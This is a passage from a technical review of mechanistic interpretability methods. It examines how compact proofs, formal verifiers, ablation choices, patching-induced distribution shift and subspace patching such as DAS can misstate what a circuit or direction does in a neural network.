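| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | 2 million | 0.702 |
| Also use cheaper approximations of other parts | 2 million | 0.283 |

The second proof relies on a property of these small transformers. From any sequence, we can make simpler ones by keeping its largest number and its last number, and filling the other places with copies of those two and at most one further number from the sequence. If the model is right on every sequence made this way, it is right on the original too. The third proof relies on the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. It considers all the numbers well below the largest one together,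 and assumes that the model attends to whichever would be most likely to make its answer wrong.

The first proof gives the best bound but involves no understanding, much as a circuit containing the whole model always scores 100 per cent. The bound therefore has to be judged alongside the proof's length. A good explanation allows a short proof with a tight bound. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for models whose attention fitted the simplified account more closely.

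When the team zeroed the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's position, accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so an ordinary ablation test would suggest that this part is irrelevant. But a worst-case proof can't ignore it without showing that it does no harm on any sequence. The gap between the accuracy of 0.9992 and the bound of 0.702 therefore reflects both what the researchers had not understood and what they could not prove without a lot of computation.

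These guarantees rule out cancellation, but not rare failures. A guaranteed accuracy of 0.9531 is still an average over inputs, and the proof establishes nothing about almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences.

Larger models pose another obstacle because unexplained errors compound. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, and a simple approximation of the final product has only a small error. But when the team approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. The errors mostly don't combine that way in practice, but the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

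In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said the project began as a way to get proofs about networks and became a way to measure explanations, because such proofs are so hard to get.

Researchers have extended the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, for example by working out the result of two successive rotations. Earlier studies had claimed to understand these networks but had missed much of their internal structure. The new explanation gave useful bounds for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the rest turned out not to fit it. The failed proofs were therefore more informative than a middling recovery score often is. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proves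 how an MLP computes its contribution when a network adds numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, which earlier work had left unexplained.

Two studies from 2026 use automated verifiers, programs that prove limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply them to circuits in image-recognition models. Their first guarantee has this form:

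for every input z in the region, distance(circuit's output on z, model's output on z) ≤ δ

This compares outputs directly and limits how much they can differ in the worst case, so differences can't cancel out or disappear in an average. Their second guarantee keeps the input fixed and covers every value that the components outside the circuit could take over a region of inputs, so the result doesn't depend on which replacement value the researcher picked. Circuits found by ordinary sampling often lacked such guarantees, and Hadad and colleagues report that tiny changes to the input could make these circuits disagree with the model.

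*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) puts a similar guaranteed limit on the gap between a language model's layer and the sparse autoencoder or transcoder that replaces it. It uses regions that contain the activations for a sentence and for versions of it with synonyms. In GPT-2, the limit grew in later layers. The largest gaps the researchers found also grew, so the increase was not just the verifier overestimating the gap. Training an autoencoder for layer 6 with verification in mind reduced the limit by about 90 per cent.

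The verifiers can't yet handle an entire language model, so each guarantee covers only one layer. The guarantee limits how much the stand-in's output can differ from the layer's, but not how much later layers might amplify that difference.

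## Equal-sized circuits ranked in the wrong order: the shift that patching causes

Later layers can also amplify the effects of an ablation. As Li and Janson pointed out, almost any replacement creates a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, and the components a circuit keeps compute new outputs from that combination.

Distribution shift occurs when a model has to work on inputs unlike its training data. Patching causes a distribution shift inside the model, even when the text is ordinary. A circuit's score therefore depends both on how much of the computation it carries out and on how well its components work with the replaced activations.

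Suppose a model has two heads that can each answer a question. Head A gives the same answer as the full model 99 per cent of the time. It multiplies its output by a background signal from another component, which always equals 1. Head B gives the same answer as the full model 90 per cent of the time and doesn't use the background signal. With mean ablation, the signal stays at 1, and a circuit containing only head A scores higher than one containing only head B. With zero ablation, the signal becomes 0 and head A outputs nothing, so the circuit with head B scores higher, even though neither head has changed.

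### A test with circuits of the same size

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng et al., October 2026) measures how often the worse of two circuits gets the higher score. It compares only circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit usually preserves more behaviour just by keeping more of the model.

They used fourteen tasks. Four involve ordinary trained language models for which earlier researchers had published a circuit:

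- **IOI**, with a circuit of 963 connections.
- **Greater-Than**, which is to complete a year so that it is later than another, as in "The war lasted from 1732 to 17". The circuit has 235 connections.
- **Docstring**, which is to complete the documentation of a Python function. The circuit has 24 connections.
- **Acronym**, which is to predict the letters of an acronym. The circuit has eight attention heads.

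The other ten tasks come from *INTERPBENCH*, a collection of small transformers with known mechanisms that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built for testing interpretability methods. For most of these, they started from a program compiled with Tracr and trained a more realistic transformer to carry out the same steps. During training, they swapped components' activations between inputs. Swapping a component assigned to a step had to change the output exactly as swapping that step's value would in the program, and swapping any other component had to leave the output unchanged.

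For each task, Geng and colleagues took the published or known circuit as a reference. They removed some of its components at random and added the same number from outside, replacing anything from a single component to 75 per cent of the circuit. On most tasks this gave 180 edited circuits, which form 16,110 pairs. They then measured two things for every circuit:

- **The score** is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the intact model's, on 100 prompts. A smaller divergence gives a higher score. They computed it three times, with resampled values, means and zeros in the complement.
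- **Held-out agreement** is the share of answers on which the circuit and the intact model agree, on 100 other prompts. (For Greater-Than, it is the share of completions that give a later year.) They always measured this with resampled values.

The score is a divergence, not a percentage, but dividing it by the fully ablated model's divergence would turn it into a recovery score without changing the order of the circuits.

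Call the circuit with higher held-out agreement B, for better, and the other W, for worse. The score misranks the pair when

agreement(B) > agreement(W), but score(W) > score(B)

Geng and colleagues don't count ties as misranked, so a score unrelated to the circuits would misrank slightly under half of all pairs.

### Greater-Than under zeros, and IOI under means

The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks.

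| Task | Pair | Resampled | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Two edited circuits | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| IOI | Reference and edited circuit | 4.4 | 33.9 | 3.9 |
| Greater-Than | Two edited circuits | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Greater-Than | Reference and edited circuit | 1.7 | 1.7 | 55.6 |
| Docstring | Two edited circuits | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Docstring | Reference and edited circuit | 8.7 | 14.0 | 29.3 |
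| Acronym | Two edited circuits | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Acronym | Reference and edited circuit | 5.8 | 15.8 | 5.8 |

On Greater-Than, replacing resampled values with zeros raised the misranking rate among edited circuits from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent, about what random ordering would give. The circuits and their held-out agreement stayed the same, so the replacement value alone caused the change. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score had held-out agreement 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

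Some of the ranking errors are extreme. After Geng and colleagues swapped half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections for others, the edited circuits gave a later year only 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 99.7 per cent for the published circuit. Yet patching with zeros gave 26 of the 30 edited circuits a higher score than the published one.

On IOI, when one of the two circuits was the reference, patching with means misranked 33.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 3.9 per cent for zeros. Most of the errors involved circuits with fairly few connections exchanged. With means, 25 of the 30 circuits with 5 per cent of their connections exchanged scored higher than the reference, but none of the 30 with half exchanged did.

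Whether means or zeros rank the IOI circuits more accurately depends on the metric, so this doesn't make zeros a safer choice. When Geng and colleagues scored the same circuits by logit difference, they misranked 5 per cent of the reference pairs when patching with means and 79 per cent when patching with zeros.

Wrong rankings were most common in the models with known mechanisms. In one of them, exchanging 75 per cent of the true mechanism cut agreement from 99.9 to about 11 per cent, yet all 30 circuits edited this way scored higher than the true mechanism when patching used zeros. When patching used means, this never happened in that model at any level of editing.

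Zero ablation is an unfair test here, though, because Gupta and colleagues trained the models with values swapped in from other inputs, which allows a component outside the mechanism to add a constant to the output. In the finished models, they found that mean-ablating such components had no effect, but zeroing them did. They suggest that the known circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation is unreliable. In either case, zeroing everything outside the reference circuit removes constants that the model depends on.

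### Circuits from automatic search

Edited circuits are artificial, so Geng and colleagues also compared circuits that four automatic methods had found. One was ACDC, the pruning algorithm from the Tracr tests. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. The researchers ran each method 30 times per task with different prompts, and from each run they took a circuit the same size as the reference circuit.

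The table covers pairs of circuits found by the same method on the four language-model tasks. The figures in brackets are the average shortfall in held-out agreement, in percentage points, when the score misranked a pair.

| Method | Resampled | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
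| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resampled values, the score misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of pairs of circuits. A researcher who used it to choose among circuits from one of these methods would fairly often reject the one that better matched the model's answers.

Choosing the wrong circuit usually made little difference. The median shortfall in the 959 pairs misranked under resampling was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 pairs had a shortfall of 5 points or more. On IOI, each circuit gives 300 answers (100 prompts, with three sets of resampled values for each), so 0.67 points is two answers. EAP-IG had the highest misranking rate, but its circuits averaged 98 per cent on IOI and 99.7 per cent on Greater-Than, so there was little difference between them to detect.

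Small differences of this kind can also come from the choice of test sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates a "noise floor" for faithfulness scores, which is how far apart two estimates of the same circuit's score can be when only the test sample changes. A difference below the floor is not evidence that one circuit is better than another. On one task the floor was about 122 percentage points, because the empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model.

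Scores are much more dependable for telling a good circuit from a random one than for choosing between two good circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits outperformed each of 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

### Disagreement without any shift

Misranking is a disagreement between two measures, and KL divergence and answer agreement can disagree for ordinary reasons. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1 on each of 100 sentences, and two circuits behave as follows:

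| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.55 on every sentence | 0.9 on 95 sentences, 0.45 on five |
| Agreement with the model | 100% | 95% |
| Average KL divergence | 0.29 | 0.02 |

Circuit A always picks the same name as the model, but only by a small margin. Circuit B copies the model exactly on 95 sentences and narrowly picks the wrong name on the other 5. Under the study's definition, the score misranks this pair, with a shortfall of 5 points, although many researchers would consider circuit B the better copy.

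Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree. They argue that the problem is not specific to KL, because scores based on logit difference and on probability difference misranked circuits at similar rates. Among circuits found by automatic search on the language-model tasks, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and in 144 of these the shortfall was at least 5 points. But the logit and probability differences would also rank circuit B higher in the example, so agreement among the three scores doesn't rule out the ordinary explanation.

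Held-out agreement is also limited because it too comes from circuits running with resampled values. If a ranking based on zeros gives a different order, a researcher needs a separate reason to trust one ranking over the other.

Geng and colleagues found 99 per cent held-out agreement for the IOI reference circuit and between 97 and 100 per cent for the ten known mechanisms. Agreement fell steadily as they exchanged more of the IOI circuit, to 95 per cent with a twentieth exchanged, 66 per cent with a fifth and 48 per cent with three-quarters. These results suggest that held-out agreement is a sensible guide when the edits are large. It is a weaker guide on Docstring, where the published circuit agreed with the model on only 34 per cent of answers and three of the four automatic methods found circuits that did slightly better on average.

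When the score also uses resampled values, both numbers come from the same kind of altered context, so the different measures and prompts explain their disagreement more easily than a difference in context does. The misranking rates under resampling are therefore weaker evidence of harm from distribution shift than the jump on Greater-Than, where only the replacement value changed.

### Restoring signals from the intact model

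Geng and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They chose 100 misranked pairs from the automatic searches, half of them from the language-model tasks. To exclude the closest calls, they required a shortfall of at least half a percentage point and a wrong ranking on both sets of prompts. The average shortfall was 3.4 points. They then put some of the original signals back:

1. They ran the intact model on each prompt and recorded its signals.
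2. They grouped the connections that at least one of the two circuits excluded, according to the component that receives them.
3. They picked some of the groups at random and supplied the intact model's signals there in place of the resampled, mean or zero values. Everything else stayed as before.
4. They recomputed both scores and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher.

They tried ten subsets at each of five levels, starting with 80 per cent of the groups restored and working down to 5 per cent. A subset counted as a repair only if it worked on both sets of prompts.

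This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that used resampled values. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups was enough. The median repair at that level restored 17 connections, all into a single component, so these rankings depended on a small part of the complement.

The experiment shows that the signals outside a circuit can determine which of two circuits scores higher, but the effect is less specific than 96 out of 100 suggests. The search had up to 50 attempts per case, and the two circuits often performed almost equally well, so many changes to the context might have reversed their order. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. It would help to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

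The larger restorations also make the score a weaker test of the circuits themselves. If a researcher restored every excluded connection, both circuits would become the intact model. At 80 per cent, much of the score may come from the restored signals.

A defender of the score could also argue that a signal a circuit needs belongs in the circuit, so the score correctly penalised its absence. The experiment can't settle this, because a restored signal might be a background condition, like the constant 1 in the example with two heads, or it might carry information about the sentence that the circuit should have computed itself. Geng and colleagues accept that restoration can supply such information, and say that restoration should not replace the score. They suggest that future methods separate the computation a circuit performs from the context it requires.

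### A fly-vision model whose averages leaked the answer

Replacement values can also raise a circuit's score by giving it information that it should have had to compute. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, found a clear case in flyvis, a neural network that is based on the fruit fly's visual system and estimates how the parts of an image are moving. Anatomical data determine which of its 64 cell types connect to which, and training on video set the strengths of those connections. There are 604 type-to-type connections, and a researcher can ablate each one.

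Dhawan looked for small sets of connections that could detect the direction of motion without the others. A set passed the test if the reduced model succeeded on at least six of eight video clips. To succeed on a clip, the reduced model had to give a direction within 45 degrees of the full model's and an estimated motion between half and twice as strong, without excessive activity. A search added connections one at a time, choosing whichever raised the score most.

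| Replacement for the other connections | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| Zeros | No set of up to 60 connections passed in any of ten models |
| Each connection's average over the same clip | A set passed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections |

Only three of the 16 successful sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the part of the network that signals the motion. The connections kept in the other 13 could not have carried information from the image to the output, so those sets are not the very compact mechanism that the second result appears to show.

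The averages carried the direction of motion instead, because Dhawan had averaged each ablated connection's signal over the clip the model was watching. Suppose a connection near the output averages 3 while the image moves right and 1 while it moves left. Fixing the connection at its average removes the moment-to-moment variation, but the rest of the network can still get the direction from the value.

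An average over many different inputs would not leak the direction, because every clip would get the same replacement. Language-model researchers face a milder version of this problem when they average over very few sentences, as Miller and colleagues suspected had happened with the IOI circuit.

To fix this, Dhawan computed the averages from separate clips showing motion in other directions. The results for single connections changed moderately, and on ordinary motion an average of 16 of the 20 most important connections stayed the same. The leak therefore did much more damage to the test of whole circuits, where hundreds of replaced connections can each contribute a little information. Dhawan searched for small circuits only with zeros and with same-clip averages, so the study doesn't establish how small a circuit could pass without the leak. The failure with zeros may come partly from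 distribution shift.

The study also shows why a test needs an upper limit. An earlier version of the test counted a set as successful if it kept more than 80 per cent of the output on one clip, and sets of two to eight connections passed. The ratio of their output to the full model's ranged from below 0 to above 3, and it exceeded 1,000 in some runs on related sets. This happens because removing most of a network can amplify or reverse what is left. On the eight-clip test, the same small sets passed on no more than two clips.

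Checking whether a circuit has a path from input to output requires no replacement values. This check would have ruled out most of the compact sets, though it can't prove that a circuit is right.

### How far patched activations lie from natural ones

The misranking and leakage results are indirect evidence of distribution shift because they come from the model's output. Researchers can also compare the patched activations directly with natural ones.

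Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, begin with a geometric argument. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and its natural values fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first number of one natural activation, (1, 0), with the second number of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape. The only convex shapes (those without dents or holes) that contain every such mixture are boxes lined up with the axes, where each number varies independently of the others.

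They then measured the shift caused by three common methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first method adds the average difference between two kinds of input to an activation. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in an activation carry a particular variable and swaps the values along them. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud would have to move to turn it into another.

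All three methods produced activations that were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Scores for sparse autoencoders therefore involve some distribution shift too, even though computing them doesn't require switching off a complement. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods or their findings.

The size of the disturbance also depends on which component is ablated. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports how far ablation moved a model's internal state from its intact value. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ablating MLP weights caused a peak shift about ten times as large as ablating the weights that compute attention keys, which help determine where a head attends. In a smaller Gemma model, it was about twice as large.

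These were small side experiments, and a state far from the intact run may still be normal for the model, since a different ordinary sentence would also move the state. But they suggest that patching can disturb two circuits of equal size very differently if the circuits exclude different kinds of components.

### When the distance is harmless

An unusual activation does no harm if later layers ignore whatever makes it unusual. Suppose the next layer multiplies an activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and patching adds a change *v*. If *Wv* = 0, then

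*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* + *Wv* = *Wh*

For example, if the layer's output depends only on the sum of two numbers, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 doesn't change that output, even if the resulting pair never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything after a given layer, and call a change behaviourally null if the final output stays the same.

They also give a case in which two quantities usually rise and fall together, but the model uses only the sign of one of them. Patching in a small positive value for that quantity in place of a large one creates a combination the model has never processed, but the output doesn't change because the sign is still positive.

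Whether a distance is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. In the example with the sum, the patch doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it changes what each weight contributes. A patch can also be harmless on one set of inputs and change the output on another. A patch becomes misleading when it activates a part of the model that is inactive on natural inputs.

In a toy experiment, Grant and colleagues trained a small network to sort artificial activations into classes, then used two versions of distributed alignment search to find the relevant directions. The standard version used only the network's output, while the other also pulled patched activations towards natural ones with the same values. Both produced the intended output more than 99 per cent of the time, but the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations was 0.032 for the standard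 version and 0.007 for the other. Despite the near-perfect scores on the original test, directions that had produced larger distances worked less well on classes held out from training, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

A similar training method also reduced the distance in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering accuracy. The researchers caution that smaller distances reduce the risk but do not remove it.

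Software for routine checks exists, but it needs care. *reward-lens* (2026) is a library for studying reward models, which score another model's answers. It records a component's natural activations, computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far a patched activation *a* lies from them:

D = √((*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for some directions varying more than others. By default, the library flags a patched activation when D is above 2. It then labels the shift pernicious if the patch has a large effect on the output, and harmless if the effect is small.

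A fixed threshold of 2 is too strict for large activations. If an activation has 1,000 normally distributed numbers, its natural values typically have a D of about 32, the square root of 1,000, so the check would flag nearly all of them. A researcher could instead set the threshold from the distances of natural activations that were not used to compute μ and Σ. The size of the effect is also an imperfect guide, because patching a component that matters should have a large effect too.

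Grant and colleagues say they have no principled method for identifying harmful shifts for every claim. They recommend that researchers report how far patched activations lie from natural ones, excluding changes that later layers ignore, and repeat the intervention in different contexts.

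## A patched direction that wakes an unused pathway

Networks often store a variable as a pattern across many neurons, so researchers sometimes patch only part of an activation. They choose a direction, which is a vector *v* of length 1, and replace only the activation's component along *v* with the component from another input. This is subspace patching. If *a* is the original activation, *p* is its component along *v*, and *p*′ is the component from the other input, then

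patched activation = *a* + (*p*′ − *p*)*v*

Everything at right angles to *v* stays the same. If the output changes as though the variable had changed, researchers commonly conclude that *v* carries the variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from the previous section, trains *v* until patching along it produces the intended output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong, because a patch can produce exactly the right output by activating a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

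### Three neurons

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It multiplies the input by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get the activations of three neurons, then multiplies those by (0, 2, 1) and adds up the results. For an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 0×1 + 2×0 + 1×1 = 1. The neurons have different roles:

- The disconnected neuron varies with the input, but its output weight is 0, so nothing depends on it.
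- The dormant neuron is always 0, but its output weight is 2, so the output would change if something activated it.
- The working neuron copies the input and passes it to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches in values from an input of 5, which has activations (5, 0, 5). The direction halfway between the disconnected and dormant neurons is *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The component along *v* is 1/√2 for the original input and 5/√2 for the input of 5, so the patch adds (4/√2)*v*, or (2, 2, 0).

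| What the researcher patches | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Working neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Disconnected neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Dormant neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Disconnected and dormant neurons, completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction halfway between those two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the halfway direction has the same effect as patching the working neuron, even though it leaves that neuron unchanged. The disconnected neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant neuron. The dormant neuron's output weight of 2 then doubles that half, which produces the full effect.

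### A direction in an MLP that the task hardly uses

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0) lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use that signal. The original circuit study found that this MLP contributed little.

The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that carries the position signal, once among the MLP's neurons and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, and measured how much of the logit difference between the names the patch removed. At 100 per cent the two names have equal logits, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit. They also counted how often the model's prediction switched to the wrong name.

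| What they patched, at the last token | Logit difference removed | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

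### Splitting the direction in two

The MLP's neurons affect the rest of the model only through its output weights, which turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation therefore have no effect on anything later. Any direction in the MLP is the sum of a part that the output weights use and a part that they ignore:

*v* = *v*(used) + *v*(ignored)

Makelov and colleagues ran two checks based on this split. One was to patch along the used part alone, which should work about as well as *v* if the model really relies on *v*. For the MLP direction, the logit difference removed fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. For the residual-stream direction, it fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. (Later layers use every dimension of the residual stream, so there the researchers counted a part as ignored if the name movers' attention ignores it.)

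The other check compared how much each part varies between sentences. In the MLP, the ignored part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the used part did. As in the three-neuron network, most of the difference between inputs came from a part with no effect of its own, and the patch transferred that difference to a part that is normally almost constant.

They also tested whether the direction depends on anything the MLP has learned. They built an MLP with random weights, trained a direction on its neurons, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the logit difference than the original direction had. An MLP's neurons pick up whatever information is in the residual stream, and its output weights can write in any direction, so they expect such a direction to exist in most MLPs that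 lie between two communicating components.

This may explain why earlier researchers could make a model state a different fact by slightly changing an MLP's weights, even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction in an MLP of GPT-2 XL can have a similar effect, such as making the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction or patched the whole MLP. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

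They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch, and supporting each direction with evidence other than the model's output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first recommendation. Its method selects subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible, rather than maximising the effect of patching, so mixing values from different inputs is less likely to create an unnatural activation.

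### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how the network represents information, and think a good method should find them.

Their main argument is that the splitting test can reject a good direction. They applied it to the working neuron, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Patching along only the part that the output weights use, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The working neuron keeps only 20 per cent of its effect, so it fails the test too.

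This result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales each part to length 1. Patching along the rescaled part gives an output of exactly 5, so the working neuron passes, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the drop larger. The halfway direction also passes. The three-neuron network has a single output, so every direction's used part lies on the same line and the test can't distinguish between them. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

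The reply's more general point still holds. Activations usually vary in some directions that later weights ignore, and a direction that the network uses may include some of that variation, so an ignored part is not suspicious in itself. The evidence against the MLP direction is that most of its effect disappears when the ignored part is removed.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. A patch that lowers the probability of one of two answers from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference but barely affects behaviour. They prefer to count switched predictions, and interpret 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything. But the model is much more confident than that on the indirect object task. At the average logit difference of about 3.5, removing 46.7 per cent lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues add that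 several heads share the position signal, so one component could matter a lot without switching many predictions.

The objection to the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only produce the answer "Rome", and we would learn little from its success about how the model recalls facts in general.

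The disagreement is about what it means for a direction to carry a variable. If it means that changing the direction changes the output as predicted, the halfway direction carries the input as well as the working neuron does. If it means that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs, we need to decide which units to describe the network in. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. So one could describe the network as having two active pathways that always cancel, instead of a disconnected neuron and a dormant one. The arithmetic is the same either way, and Makelov and colleagues accept that nothing in this small network favours their description.

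They argue that heads and MLPs are natural units in GPT-2 because these components tend to do different jobs, and that strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably uncommon. The random MLP also supports their argument, since it had learned nothing about names. Theirs seems to me the better argument if the claim is about the model's mechanism. A researcher who only wants to control the output can still use the direction.

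### How often training finds a spare pathway

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how readily DAS uses a spare pathway. They added hidden pathways to four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before. The researchers could switch the pathways off to see which patches depended on them.

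One task had the model choose between "he" and "she" after an opening such as "The king from Paris said that". Pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 per cent of successful DAS patches. That share was often much lower on subject–verb agreement, and in GPT-2 it was at most about 7 per cent. DAS training seems to use an unused pathway when it is easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism.

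In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring, but the check can miss unused pathways. In tests with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of the patches that relied on out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen also found possible natural cases in Qwen2.5-7B when they prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions.

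### When a part has more effect than the whole

Even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful to the model, removed more of the logit difference than the whole residual stream did. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-neuron network the sum is exact:

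| Direction patched | Change in output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +4 |
| All three, which is the whole activation | +4 |

A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back. A training objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect will favour such a part. When all the inputs share one direction on which the output depends, the most that a single direction can achieve is approximately

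largest effect / effect of the whole = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between that direction and the average change in the activation. In the three-neuron network, θ is about 72 degrees and the ratio is 2.08. Patching along the best direction would give an output of about 9.3, although replacing the entire input gives only 5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the excess in fourteen language models on 90 tasks. Their unit, T, is the change in the log odds between two answers when the whole input is replaced by another. They began with the last activation before the output, where patching the whole state has an effect of exactly 1 T. DAS trained with cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability for the other input's answer, had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 T, depending on the model. The effect was significantly above 1 T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task.

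They then changed only the training objective, so that DAS minimised the squared difference from T. Starting from the same random directions, DAS now had an effect that was typically within 3 per cent of T. Most of the excess had therefore come from the original objective.

Earlier in the network, they tested 18,221 combinations of layer and position in the sentence across six small models. At 16,489 of them, patching the direction learned with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. At 4,300 combinations, patching the direction changed the output although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when another part of the sentence was patched with it. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 T.

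Much of the excess involved attention. A patched direction can increase attention from the last word to a position that would otherwise receive little. When the researchers held attention at its original values, 58 per cent of the total excess disappeared, while patching the whole state kept 90 per cent of its effect.

The same comparison changes how to interpret some published scores. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate linguistic features, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead, which had counted in favour of DAS, to the excess rather than to DAS finding better places in the network. Counting switched predictions, as Wu and colleagues prefer, can hide the excess, because once patching the whole state switches every prediction, a direction with three times the effect gets the same score.

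### Patching the whole state as a control

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect with a control:

1. Patch the whole state at the same place, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and take the larger effect that the place contributes.
2. Divide the learned effect by this number. Any excess over 1 is not, by itself, stronger evidence about the place.
3. If patching the whole state has no clear positive effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

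They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had to judge a review containing "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it".

| Place | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 T | 0.54 T | 0.44 T |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 T | 0.10 T | 0.09 T |
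| Last activation before the output | 2.98 T | 1 T | 2.98 T |

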